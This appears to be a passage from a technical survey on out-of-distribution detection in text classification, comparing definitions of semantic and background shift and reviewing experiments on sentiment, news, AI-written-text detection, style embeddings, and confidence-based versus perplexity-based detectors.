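| Review edited to reverse its sentiment | Semantic | Covariate | Covariate |
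| Headline from a withheld news class | Semantic | Semantic | Covariate or undefined |

**Book reviews** cause no disagreement as long as the input is the whole review. A classifier that received only short phrases could run into the "it doesn't run" problem, in which case the relation between phrase and label would have changed.

The meal-voucher request is a semantic shift under the first two definitions, because it fits no label and lacks the features that distinguish one supported intent from another. It is not a semantic shift under the changed-relation definition, because the annotator's rule for labelling requests stayed the same.

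Some systems answer questions about a passage by picking out the words that contain the answer. For an **unanswerable question**, the passage does not contain the answer, so every choice is wrong, just as every intent is wrong for the voucher request. But developers can give the system a "no answer" output and train it on examples. The same question then belongs to a known class, so whether it counts as semantic shift under the new-label definition depends on which outputs the developers choose.

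The feature split has a different problem here. The relevant feature is whether the passage contains an answer. If every passage in the training data contains one, this feature is constant there, so it is independent of the label and meets the condition for a background feature. It is semantic only in a wider population that includes unanswerable questions.

The definitions disagree most about edited reviews. When an annotator turns a negative review into a positive one, the correct label is still on the list, and any reader would always have called the edited text positive. Neither the set of labels nor the relation between text and label has changed. Arora and colleagues still call the shift semantic because the edits target the words that decide the label.

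Their equations do not clearly support this conclusion. Suppose that half of the original reviews are positive and that the edits simply exchange praise and blame. Half of the edited reviews are then positive too, so the overall mix of praise and blame is unchanged. If that mix were independent of everything else in the text, as the equations require, the edited collection would have the same distribution as the original. Any shift must therefore come from details that the edits leave in place, such as one typical of complaints in a review that is now favourable. *Text Meets Topology* similarly replaces some words with antonyms, turning "Recent advances" into "Ancient advances", and groups this with synonym replacement as an "attribute-level" shift, separate from the shift in labels.

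**The withheld headline** comes from an experiment by Arora and colleagues, who trained a classifier on the five most frequent classes in a collection of HuffPost news and used the other 36 as OOD data. It resembles the voucher request, except that the headline already had a label, which the experimenters removed from the list. The relation between headlines and labels already existed and did not change, so it is even more natural here to read the definition literally and call this a covariate shift. Few researchers would accept that result, which is a good reason to define new classes by the list of labels and not by $p(y\mid x)$.

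### How different must a class be to count as new?

Suppose a news classifier has the label "wellness" and receives a headline from a withheld class called "healthy living". The label is new, but an editor might well have filed the headline under "wellness". A headline about a football match is new in a much stronger sense, but the new-label definition does not distinguish between the two.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same problem in image benchmarks. Some "new" labels are close to known ones, like "African bush elephant" and "African elephant". Others overlap with them, like "corn" and "food". An image can also contain a known class that its label leaves out, such as a T-shirt in an image labelled "athlete". They compare deciding what counts as OOD to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can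 remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Since no exact cutoff is defensible, they propose measuring the degree of shift.

To do this, they used CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. They composed short descriptions that differed only in the object or only in the style, and trained a rotation of the vectors to separate the two. After the rotation, the first half of each vector mainly reflects the object and the second half mainly the style. Because CLIP places an image close to a text that describes it, the same rotation also works on images. The semantic shift of a new image $x$ is the distance from its object half to that of the most similar image in the familiar dataset:

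$$D_{\text{sem}}(x)=\min_i\; d\big(x_{\text{sem}},\,x^{(i)}_{\text{sem}}\big).$$

The covariate shift is calculated the same way, but on the style half. Long and colleagues divided each measure into eight levels and used them to sort a large collection of images into 64 groups.

For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest semantic level to the highest. The same detector can therefore perform very differently on two benchmarks that both consist entirely of new classes. MSP gained about 5.6 points per semantic level and lost about 2 per covariate level. GradNorm, a score based on the size of a network's gradients, gained only 1.3 points per semantic level. The nearest-neighbour detector gained the most, 6.6 points per level, but it may have had an advantage because the levels are also nearest-neighbour distances, measured in CLIP's space instead of the classifier's.

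When the style changed drastically, as in computer-generated images that resemble paper cut-outs, many detectors instead did better as the covariate shift grew, apparently because the style alone made the images look unfamiliar.

Shift levels make comparisons between detectors more informative, but a working system still has to accept or reject each input, so someone has to choose the level at which it starts rejecting inputs.

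The general idea carries over to text easily, and *Text Meets Topology* contains a coarse version of it. A language model chose which classes to withhold, picking ones that were either similar to the remaining classes (such as machine learning and theory) or dissimilar (such as machine learning and music). The measuring method is harder to transfer. A description like "a papercut of a dog" names the object and the style in separate words, whereas a film review mixes its verdict with its subject and tone. A text version would need pairs of texts that differ only in what decides the label, and the edited film reviews come close, but only for sentiment.

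### Differences that the labels make detectable

Long and several of the same colleagues later replaced the general notion of semantic content with one that depends on the classifier's labels. They set it out in Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*. In the simplest version, each input is a vector, and each known class $i$ forms a round cloud of points, a normal distribution with centre $\mu_i$. The semantic difference space $\mathcal S$ contains every direction that one can build from the differences between class centres, and the covariate space $\mathcal C$ contains the directions at right angles to it:

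$$\mathcal S=\operatorname{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\dots,\mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\},\qquad \mathcal C=\{c:\langle s,c\rangle=0\ \text{for all } s\in\mathcal S\}.$$

Suppose the first coordinate of a review's vector measures praise and the second measures how much the review is about books. Positive film reviews centre on $(2,0)$ and negative ones on $(-2,0)$. The centres differ by $(4,0)$, so $\mathcal S$ is the praise axis. Positive book reviews centre on $(2,5)$ and differ from positive film reviews only within $\mathcal C$. Long and colleagues proved that a linear classifier, once fully trained, gives no weight to directions in $\mathcal C$. Its outputs therefore have the same distribution for positive book reviews as for positive film reviews, and no detector based on those outputs can separate the two groups.

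A difference within $\mathcal S$ is necessary for detection but not sufficient. Reviews centred on $(0,0)$, with neither praise nor blame, would get probabilities near 50%, and MSP could flag them. Reviews centred on $(10,0)$ would get a higher MSP than the known classes, so MSP would miss them. A simulation with four known classes agreed with the theorem. When the new class differed only within $\mathcal C$, the AUROC of MSP was between 50.5% and 51.6%. When its centre lay halfway between two known classes, the AUROC was between 78.4% and 79.5%.

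The definition again divides features, but now according to the labels. Long and colleagues demonstrated this by withholding 26 of 126 dog breeds from training. One image classifier learned the other 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. Its MSP was almost useless for detecting the withheld breeds, with an AUROC of 51.4%, and none of the other 14 methods exceeded 53%. A second classifier, trained on the 100 breeds as separate classes, reached 74.0% with MSP. Only the first classifier saw the 99 other classes, but that difference is unlikely to explain why it failed to detect the withheld breeds.

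Experiments with image styles fit the theory less neatly. Classifiers trained to name objects should ignore style, and MSP had an AUROC of only 53.0% when clip art was the unfamiliar style. But it reached 80.4% with quick line drawings. The classifiers still named 61.7% of the objects correctly in clip art but only 14.5% in the line drawings, so the drawings had probably lost many of the features that distinguish objects. A large enough change of style can evidently become a semantic difference.

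Long and colleagues experimented only on images and simulated vectors, and name text sentiment as a subject for future work. Their linear theorem does not depend on images, so it would also apply to a linear classifier on top of fixed text embeddings, if the embeddings in each class were distributed as the theorem assumes. Their theorem for more general networks assumes that the parts of the input are independent, which words in a sentence are not. They also trained the networks for the dog and style experiments from scratch, whereas text classifiers usually start from a language model already trained on a great deal of other text, and may retain differences between inputs that no label requires.

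Still, the theory makes a useful prediction for text. With $k$ labels, $\mathcal S$ has at most $k-1$ dimensions: one for a sentiment classifier and up to 149 for an assistant with 150 intents. The counterpart of the dog experiment would be an assistant that labels every flight request "travel" and has other labels like "banking" and "music". It might not distinguish a meal-voucher request from the travel requests it was trained on. An assistant with separate labels for booking, changing and cancelling flights would be more likely to do so.

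Long and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should draw their OOD examples from shifts within $\mathcal S$, so an unseen dog breed is a fair test only for a classifier that has learned breeds. This is sensible for comparing detectors but a poor guide to which inputs a system should reject. Neither the assistant whose only label is "travel" nor the one with finer labels can issue a meal voucher, and users need both to decline the request.

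## Why topic, style and label are hard to separate in text

To apply any of these definitions to real data, a researcher has to decide which properties of an input determine its label. This is hard in text because the same few words can indicate the topic, the style and the label.

### Topic, register, genre, style and domain

A text's **topic** is what it is about. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) distinguishes topic from content, which is more specific. Paraphrases have the same content, whereas two people's descriptions of different hobbies share only a topic.

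Other terms describe how a text is written. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a paper on editing the output of language models, summarises how the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad distinguish three of them. **Register** is variation that comes from the situation, such as a chat between friends or a court hearing. **Genre** is variation that comes from the format, such as a letter or a headline. **Style** is variation in vocabulary and grammar that comes from neither. Some researchers use "style" more narrowly, for the habits that make an individual writer recognisable.

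The table changes one invented sentence in each of these ways, and then changes its sentiment.

| What changes | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing (from a film review) | The film was too long, and I was bored by the end. |
| Topic | The flight was too long, and I was bored by the end. |
| Register (a message to a friend) | omg that film went on forever, so bored by the end |
| Genre (a headline) | Overlong film bores reviewer |
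| Style (another writer's habits) | Too long, this film; by the end, I was bored. |
| Sentiment | The film was long, and I was gripped to the end. |

Even here, most of the changes affect more than one property. "Went on forever" is a stronger complaint than "too long". Calling a film too long criticizes its editing, while calling a flight too long may only mean that the destination is far away, so changing the topic also changes the criticism. In real text, the properties also tend to vary together. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of people who write formally about their careers and informally about their hobbies.

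**Domain** is the loosest of the terms. In language technology it usually means text from one source, so it combines topic, genre, register and the habits of a community of writers. Wegmann and colleagues treat each subreddit (a discussion forum on Reddit) as a domain, and mention earlier work that used 24 Amazon product categories. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five domains in HC3, a collection of text by people and by ChatGPT: finance, medicine, open-domain question answering, Reddit and Wikipedia. Finance and medicine are topics, question answering is a task, and Reddit and Wikipedia are websites.

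Moving from IMDB film reviews to Goodreads book reviews keeps the genre the same but changes the topic, the website and the reviewers all at once. If a classifier's accuracy falls, we can't tell from the fall alone which of these changes caused it.

### The task decides what counts as background

Whether a property of a text, such as its topic or style, counts as background depends on the classifier's task. Book reviews are a background shift for a classifier that predicts the sentiment of film reviews, but a semantic shift for one that sorts reviews by type of product and has no label for books.

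| Task | What decides the label | Typical background |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | The opinion | Topic, genre, author's style |
| Classifying news | Topic | Opinion, author's style |
| Identifying an author | Author's style | Topic, opinion |
| Detecting AI-written text | Mostly style | Topic |

Even sentiment can be background. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a classifier read a product review and predicted whether the product was in the category "Clothing". The customer's opinion of the product should not have affected the prediction.

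According to *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, research on style transfer (rewriting text in a different style) commonly treats sentiment as a style, alongside formality and simplicity. If style counts as background, reversing a review's sentiment would then be a background shift even for a sentiment classifier, although it changes the label the classifier is meant to predict.

*CoCoNUTS* (2025), which is about detecting AI-written peer reviews, reverses the usual roles of style and content by treating style as uninformative and basing the decision on content. This makes sense if reviewers may use a language model to polish their English but have to form their own opinions. Its definition of style includes vocabulary, sentence length, the order of arguments and perplexity. A detector score based on perplexity would therefore partly measure style, which is background in this task.

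### AI-written text from an unfamiliar domain

People and language models can write about the same topics, so a classifier that detects machine-written text should not depend on topic. Shen and colleagues tested what happens when the topic changes. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that many text classifiers build on, to recognise machine-written text in MAGE, a benchmark of about 437,000 texts in ten domains. The machine-written texts in MAGE come from 27 language models.

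Their AUROC figures measure how well the classifier separates machine-written from human-written text, not how well a detector recognises unfamiliar input. They also measured how many machine-written texts the classifier caught with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

In one experiment, a classifier for detecting machine-written text was trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth, with each domain held out in turn. The labels and the set of language models stayed the same. On average, AUROC was 93.4% on the held-out domains, compared with 98.2% on familiar ones, and the classifier caught 58.8% of machine-written texts, compared with 80.1%. Results varied widely by domain. The classifier caught 86.6% of machine-written texts in a domain of online arguments but only 27.4% in one of news articles.

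The probabilities were worse than the AUROC suggests. Of 5,000 human-written texts from the held-out domains, the classifier gave 3,019 a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written, even though the two labels still covered every text. AUROC stayed high because it depends only on the order of the scores, and machine-written texts usually scored even higher.

The domains in this experiment include Yelp reviews, news articles and scientific writing, which differ in genre and register as well as topic. Shen and colleagues' claim that the experiment isolates the effect of topic therefore seems too strong.

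They also tested the classifier on other benchmarks, where both the domain and the language models could be unfamiliar.

| Test texts for the classifier trained on MAGE | AUROC | Machine-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, familiar domains | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| MAGE, held-out domains (average) | 93.4% | 58.8% |
| HC3 | 98.8% | 89.6% |
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 93.1% | 52.9% |
| MIRAGE (five mixed domains) | 78.7% | 24.2% |
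| FAID (academic writing) | 71.8% | 3.8% |

A larger change did not always reduce performance more. The classifier did better on HC3 than on familiar domains, perhaps because HC3's machine-written texts come from an early version of ChatGPT and are easy to recognise. Transfer in the opposite direction could be much worse. A smaller RoBERTa classifier trained on IntelLabs was nearly perfect on new peer reviews but had an AUROC of only 53.3% on MAGE.

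"Machine-written" may also mean different things in different benchmarks. FAID has a third label for texts that people and models wrote together, and the training examples in MIRAGE are texts that GPT-3.5 polished. Part of the decline on these benchmarks could therefore come from a change in how texts are labeled rather than from unfamiliar topics or models.

Human writing also changes over time. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) trained a method for estimating how much of a collection language models wrote, using scientific abstracts from 2010. The method estimated that language models had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share was close to zero. Style distinguishes the labels in this task, but some of it is evidently background too, since the way scientists write changed over the decade and the correct label did not. So it is too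 coarse to assign all of style to either the label or the background.

### Predicting the label and deciding it

There are two common tests of whether a feature is relevant to the label. Under the **informativeness** test, a feature is relevant if knowing it helps predict the label in the available data. Arora and colleagues use this test in their four equations. Under the **invariance** test, a feature is relevant if changing it would change the correct label.

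Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, showed that the tests can disagree in both directions. His example uses simple sentences like "The pizza was delicious", in which the sentiment depends on the verb and the adjective but not on the food. Suppose that reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi:

$$p(\text{pizza},+)=p(\text{sushi},-)=\frac{1+\alpha}{4},\qquad p(\text{pizza},-)=p(\text{sushi},+)=\frac{1-\alpha}{4}.$$

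The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the preference. If it is 0.6, then 40% of all sentences praise pizza and 10% criticise it, so a sentence about pizza is positive 80% of the time. The word "pizza" therefore helps predict the label, but changing the food does not change the label, since "The sushi was delicious" is just as positive as "The pizza was delicious".

Because of negation, a word can affect the label without predicting it by itself. "Was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are negative. If all four are equally common, half the sentences that contain "delicious" are positive and half are negative, so the word alone doesn't predict the label. But replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" always reverses the label.

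Applying Arora and colleagues' equations to one word at a time would make "pizza" a semantic feature, because it depends on the label, and "delicious" a background feature, because it does not. Few people would classify the words that way. Treating the verb and adjective as one feature solves the problem with "delicious", but "pizza" would still count as semantic.

The perfect balance in the negation example is very unlikely in real reviews, so nearly every word is at least slightly informative about the label. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the correlations that threaten a classifier's reliability requires knowledge of the task. He is most concerned about features that are informative even though changing them would not change the label, because such correlations often fail in a new domain. For example, a new group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are much less likely to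 use "amazing" as a complaint. He cites Biber for the principle that frequencies change more readily between kinds of text than basic facts about the language do, although words like "unpredictable" are exceptions.

### Are all correlations with single words spurious?

Eisenstein was responding to a stronger claim. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argued that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. With two labels, their ideal is that

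$$p(y\mid x_i)=0.5\quad\text{for every feature } x_i .$$

"Competency Problems" (Gardner et al., 2021) argues that a competent reader would not judge a review by the word "amazing" alone, because the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. The paper accepts that a developer who only wants accurate predictions should use the correlation between the word and positive reviews. Its argument concerns datasets that are meant to test whether a machine understands language.

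They model biased data collection as follows. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative texts, but whoever compiles the dataset discards a negative text that contains it with probability $r$. All the positive texts remain and a fraction $1-r$ of the negative ones, so among texts with the word

$$p(+\mid\text{amazing})=\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5, two thirds of them are positive. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias but makes small biases statistically detectable. If 60% of the texts with a given word are positive, the excess over one half is 2 standard errors with 100 texts and 20 with 10,000. Gardner and colleagues do not claim that people collect data this way, only that the results are similar.

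Gardner and colleagues applied a statistical test to SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, and found that a great many words were correlated with a label. A model trained on SNLI had learned some of these correlations. Given a single word as input, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most strongly correlated words than for the least correlated. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect may be different in full sentences.

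They also considered whether editing texts removes such correlations. Under strong independence assumptions, which they concede human edits cannot meet, edits should reverse the label about half the time to remove them. In a set of edited IMDB reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations between words and labels looked much the same as in the originals. This supports the earlier point that exchanging praise and blame need not change the overall mix.

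Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argued in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words removes too few spurious correlations. Their example is a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model could memorise the phrases and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would leave the same problem in longer phrases, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn from. They also consider some correlations worth learning, because readers have to fill in what writers leave unstated with reasonable assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift.

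The ideal of uninformative words would also not help identify background, because in a dataset that met it, every word taken by itself would satisfy the condition for a background feature. Gardner and colleagues did not intend the ideal for that purpose.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) develops the idea behind the invariance test into a more useful division, based on two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that changing a given feature would change a given label, in texts that have both. The *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label, in texts that have neither.

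A director's name in a film review has a low probability of being either necessary or sufficient for the sentiment label, because replacing "Spielberg" rarely affects the review's sentiment. The word "not" often has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, since its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A classifier should therefore ignore the name but has to use "not". Joshi and colleagues found that deleting information about a feature that, like "not", is necessary but not sufficient from a model's internal representation significantly reduced the model's accuracy.

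Both probabilities depend on context. Joshi and colleagues point out that the title "Titanic" can be necessary to the label in a review that describes another film as "on a similar level as Titanic". Film titles are among the clearest examples of background in a review, yet they can occasionally determine its sentiment.

Testing whether a model relies too heavily on one feature is also difficult, because changing the label while keeping that feature fixed means changing something else. Joshi and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa assumes that one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. On sentence pairs where this assumption is wrong, RoBERTa's accuracy was 56.2% in a specially written test set and 93.6% in pairs from MNLI. The specially written set also required understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, so the low accuracy was not necessarily due to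 the shared words.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues apply the idea of invariance to a classifier's predictions. Let $Z$ be a property that an analyst thinks should not matter, such as a film's genre. Let $X(z)$ be the review that the same person would have written if the genre had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to genre if

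$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all genres } z \text{ and } z'.$$

Nobody can observe both reviews, so testers often substitute a word, for example turning "tasty Mexican food" into "tasty Indian food". *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test and contrasts it with a sensitivity test, which makes the smallest change that should reverse the label.

Veitch and colleagues looked instead for statistical patterns that an invariant classifier must show in ordinary data. They found that the required pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

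A film's star rating reflects an opinion that the reviewer held before writing, so the label causes the text. An invariant classifier's predictions must then be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating:

$$f(X)\perp Z\mid Y.$$

The predictions may still differ by genre overall. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings, an accurate classifier will predict higher ratings for romantic comedies.

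With helpfulness votes, the text influences the label rather than the reverse, because people read a review before voting on it. Suppose the analyst wants the predicted votes $f(X)$ not to depend on the review's sentiment $Z$, and that some common cause links sentiment to votes. Book reviewers, for example, might be more upbeat than clothing reviewers and also get more votes. The predictions must then have the same distribution for favourable and unfavourable reviews, $f(X)\perp Z$.

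The pattern for star ratings has the same form as independence given the label, the condition missing from Arora and colleagues' four equations. Unlike equation 3, the pattern does not require the background to be independent of the label, so it allows for genres that really do get better ratings.

To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues added an artificial background property to Amazon reviews by altering the words "the" and "a" in some of them. They then trained classifiers on the reviews with a penalty for departing from one pattern or the other. When the penalty matched the causal direction, reversing the alterations changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the other penalty.

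They then used sentiment as the background property and deliberately correlated it with helpfulness. A classifier trained without a penalty learned to rely on sentiment, and its accuracy fell below chance when the test data had the opposite correlation. The matching penalty made accuracy much more stable but lowered it somewhat on data like the training data. The wrong penalty could be harmful, and in the clothing-recognition task it made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

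The method requires the analyst to choose $Z$ and know the causal direction. If something else, such as a reviewer's age, influences both the genre and the relevant part of the text, the penalty may remove useful information. The statistical patterns are also necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

Veitch and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the most accurate invariant classifier in the training domain remains the most accurate invariant classifier in a new domain. The causal structure and label proportions must stay the same, but the correlation between background and label may change. When readers label a text after reading it, the theorem also excludes cases in which the topic changes how the text relates to the label, as it does with "unpredictable".

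### Can an embedding keep style apart from content?

If embeddings represented style and content separately, a developer could choose which one a detector responds to. Wegmann and colleagues tried to train embeddings that represent style alone. They trained RoBERTa on comments from 100 subreddits to place two comments by the same author closer together than comments by different authors. But authors tend to return to the same topics, so the model can succeed by recognising the topic. To make this harder, the researchers chose the comment by a different author either at random, from the same subreddit, or from the same conversation.

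In one test, a model has to pick the sentence that matches the style of a starting sentence, while the other option matches its content. For example, given "gonna be late, sorry!!", the model should choose "u seen my keys??" over "I apologise, but I will be late". A model that chose at random would be right half the time.

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa before training on authors | 5% |
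| Other author chosen at random | 24% |
| Other author from the same subreddit | 32% |
| Other author from the same conversation | 42% |

Stricter control of the topic clearly helped, but even the best model matched sentences by content more often than by style. The task is hard because the wrong answer usually shares many words with the starting sentence. The best model's accuracy also varied with the kind of style, from 69% for formality to 24% for complexity and 4% for contractions like "don't".

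Even when comments come from the same conversation, their content can still give clues to who wrote them. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one comment mentions "my husband" and another mentions "my wife", the two probably have different authors.

*StyleDistance* (2024) controls content more directly. It trains a model on near-exact paraphrases, written by a large language model, that differ in chosen aspects of style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared this approach with others in a benchmark of 40 models and 96 datasets. On tasks that include a distractor with matching content but the wrong style, the StyleDistance model was right 44.2% of the time, and a version trained only on synthetic examples was right 46.1% of the time. Wegmann and colleagues' 2022 model scored 32.3% and the original RoBERTa 10.3%. However, the StyleDistance models had trained on two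 of the eleven datasets used for these tasks, and without those two their lead over the 2022 model shrank to about 2 points.

Another part of the benchmark measures whether embeddings can be used to tell if two passages have the same author. The passages come in sets that differ in how useful the topic is as a clue. The table gives the AUROC of four models on the easiest set, where the topic helps, and the hardest, where it does not.

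| Model | How it was trained | Topic helps | Topic does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina Embeddings v3 | To represent meaning | 88.8% | 44.8% |
| STAR | To match texts by the same author | 88.4% | 58.3% |
| StyleDistance | On paraphrases in different styles | 75.5% | 62.2% |
| Wegmann and colleagues' model | To match authors within a conversation | 79.4% | 65.6% |

The ranking of the four models almost reverses between the easy set, where authors write about different subjects, and the hard set, where the subject does not help identify them. An embedding of meaning is the best on the easy set but falls below chance on the hard set. The models meant to ignore content do worse on the easy set because they discard useful information about the topic. Even the best of them reaches only 65.6% on the hard set.

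Which model ranks first overall also depends on how one defines style. Rivera Soto and colleagues calculated two overall scores. One reflects the tasks researchers have used in the past, most of which involve authorship. The other uses an explicit definition of style that rewards independence from content. LUAR-CRUD, a model trained to match authors, came first on the score for past tasks, and StyleDistance came first on the other.

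Better training may improve these results, but a complete separation may not exist. Rivera Soto and colleagues caution that style and content might overlap. *Formalizing Style in Personal Narratives* (2025) draws on a school of linguistics in which meaning emerges through the writer's choices of language in context. On that view, calling a film "a bit long" instead of "interminable" changes the judgement as well as the style.

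Separating style cleanly from content would not be enough to extend Long and colleagues' measure of semantic shift to sentiment, because a reviewer can express a verdict through content ("I left after an hour") or almost entirely through style ("Well. That was certainly a film.").

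## How classifier confidence and perplexity respond to each shift

A detector that uses a classifier's confidence and one that uses perplexity can give opposite results for the same text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* explains this by splitting a text's features into a semantic part, $\phi_s$, and a background part, $\phi_b$. In theory, confidence depends only on the semantic part, while perplexity depends on both.

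### Why confidence ignores the background

A classifier's confidence is an estimate of $p(y\mid x)$, which Bayes' rule expresses in terms of how common such texts are under each label:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(\phi_s,\phi_b\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(\phi_s,\phi_b\mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

If the two parts are independent given the label, which is the condition missing from the four equations, then $p(\phi_s,\phi_b\mid y)=p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b\mid y)$. Equation 3 says that the background does not depend on the label, so the last factor is just $p(\phi_b)$. It appears in every term and cancels:

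$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(\phi_s\mid y')\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y')}=\frac{p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(\phi_s\mid y')\,p(y')}=p(y\mid\phi_s).$$

In the earlier example, half of all reviews are positive, and "beautifully" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. A review that contains the word is positive with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. If it also contains "screenplay", which appears in 10% of reviews of either kind, the 0.30 and 0.05 become 0.030 and 0.005, and the probability is still 86%. If the second word is instead "paperback", which appears in only 0.01% of reviews of either kind, both numbers are a thousand times smaller, but the probability is still 86%.

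That thousandfold drop raises perplexity. By equation 2, the logarithm of a text's probability is a sum, $\log p(x)=\log p(\phi_s)+\log p(\phi_b)$, and perplexity is calculated from its average over the tokens. Unusual wording therefore raises perplexity even when it is unrelated to the label. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) supports this reading with results from OLMo, a language model whose training data are public. A statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occur in those data.

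The cancellation applies to the true probabilities in the population that produced the training data. If that population contains no book reviews, $p(\phi_b)$ is zero for a book review and the fraction becomes 0/0. The algebra then gives no prediction, and whether the film-review classifier stays confident depends on how it generalises.

Yang and colleagues proved a similar result about the internal representations of image classifiers trained on a single domain. They also tested whether pretraining on varied images prevents the loss of background information. A network pretrained this way and then trained to classify images from one domain still accepted 38.9% of images from other domains when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. RoBERTa's general pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier built on it will detect a change of background.

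### A simulation with 200 dimensions

Arora and colleagues first compared the two kinds of detector on artificial data. Each input was a list of 200 numbers, drawn from one of two normal distributions that stood for two classes. The averages of the classes, $\mu^0$ and $\mu^1$, differed only in the semantic dimensions. Their classifier used linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its log odds are then a weighted sum of the input's numbers:

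$$\log\frac{p(y=1\mid x)}{p(y=0\mid x)}=w^{\top}x+b,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^1-\mu^0).$$

The classes have the same average in every background dimension, so the classifier gives those dimensions a weight of zero, and changing them cannot affect its confidence. The other detector used the probability density of the whole input, and this density is the counterpart of perplexity.

To create a semantic shift, they used 40 semantic and 160 background dimensions and replaced a growing share of the semantic features. The overlap rate $r$ is the share that the familiar and unfamiliar inputs still have in common:

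$$r=\frac{|\mu_s\cap\mu_s^{\text{Shift}}|}{|\mu_s|}.$$

The semantic shift therefore grows as $r$ falls. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the formula and the results clearly contradict it.) The experiment varied $r$ in steps of 10 percentage points, with 20 random trials at each step. Both detectors were near chance when all the features overlapped and nearly perfect when none did. In between, confidence generally did better, probably because the density also includes 160 unchanged dimensions, which add only noise.

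The background-shift experiment added the same amount to every background dimension and varied how many of the 200 dimensions were background. The density-based detector improved as that number grew, but detection by classifier confidence did not improve at all. An invented example shows why the density-based detector needs a change across many dimensions. If every dimension has a variance of 1, an input's squared distance from its class average is about 200, with a standard deviation of about 20. Moving 160 background dimensions by 0.5 each adds an average of $160\times0.25=40$ to that distance, enough for an AUROC of about 90%. Moving only 20 of them adds an average of 5, which gives an AUROC of about 57%.

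The simulation uses the same assumptions as the derivation. It confirms the algebra and shows how large the effects can be, but checking whether the assumptions are accurate enough to be useful requires tests on real text.

### Fourteen pairs of datasets

For the experiments on text, Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa to classify the ID texts and used its MSP as one score. They trained the language model GPT-2 further on the same texts and used its perplexity as the other. The models were similar in size, with 110 million and 117 million parameters. They also trained an "oracle" on word counts from a mixture of ID and OOD test texts, to estimate how well a detector could do if it had already seen the unfamiliar texts.

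Only two of the fourteen pairs were semantic shifts. On the HuffPost headlines with 36 withheld classes, MSP had an AUROC of 78.9% and perplexity had 60.2%. The other pair came from DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia texts in 14 classes, and the classifier learned four of them. On that pair, MSP had an AUROC of 88.8% and perplexity had 75.4%.

Two dataset pairs give only weak support for a general claim about semantic shift, and the result for DBPedia depends on the measure. Perplexity did better there by the paper's version of FAR95, which counts rejected ID texts. The oracle scored only 72.0% on the news pair, less than MSP, so it is a poor estimate of the best possible performance.

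The evidence on background shift is far more extensive than the evidence on semantic shift. The table gives AUROC for the two detectors and the classifier's accuracy on ID and OOD texts. SST-2 contains short extracts from film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. The last six pairs are for natural language inference.

| ID | OOD | Perplexity | MSP | Accuracy on ID | Accuracy on OOD |
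|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6% | 61.8% | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | 90.1% | 67.5% |
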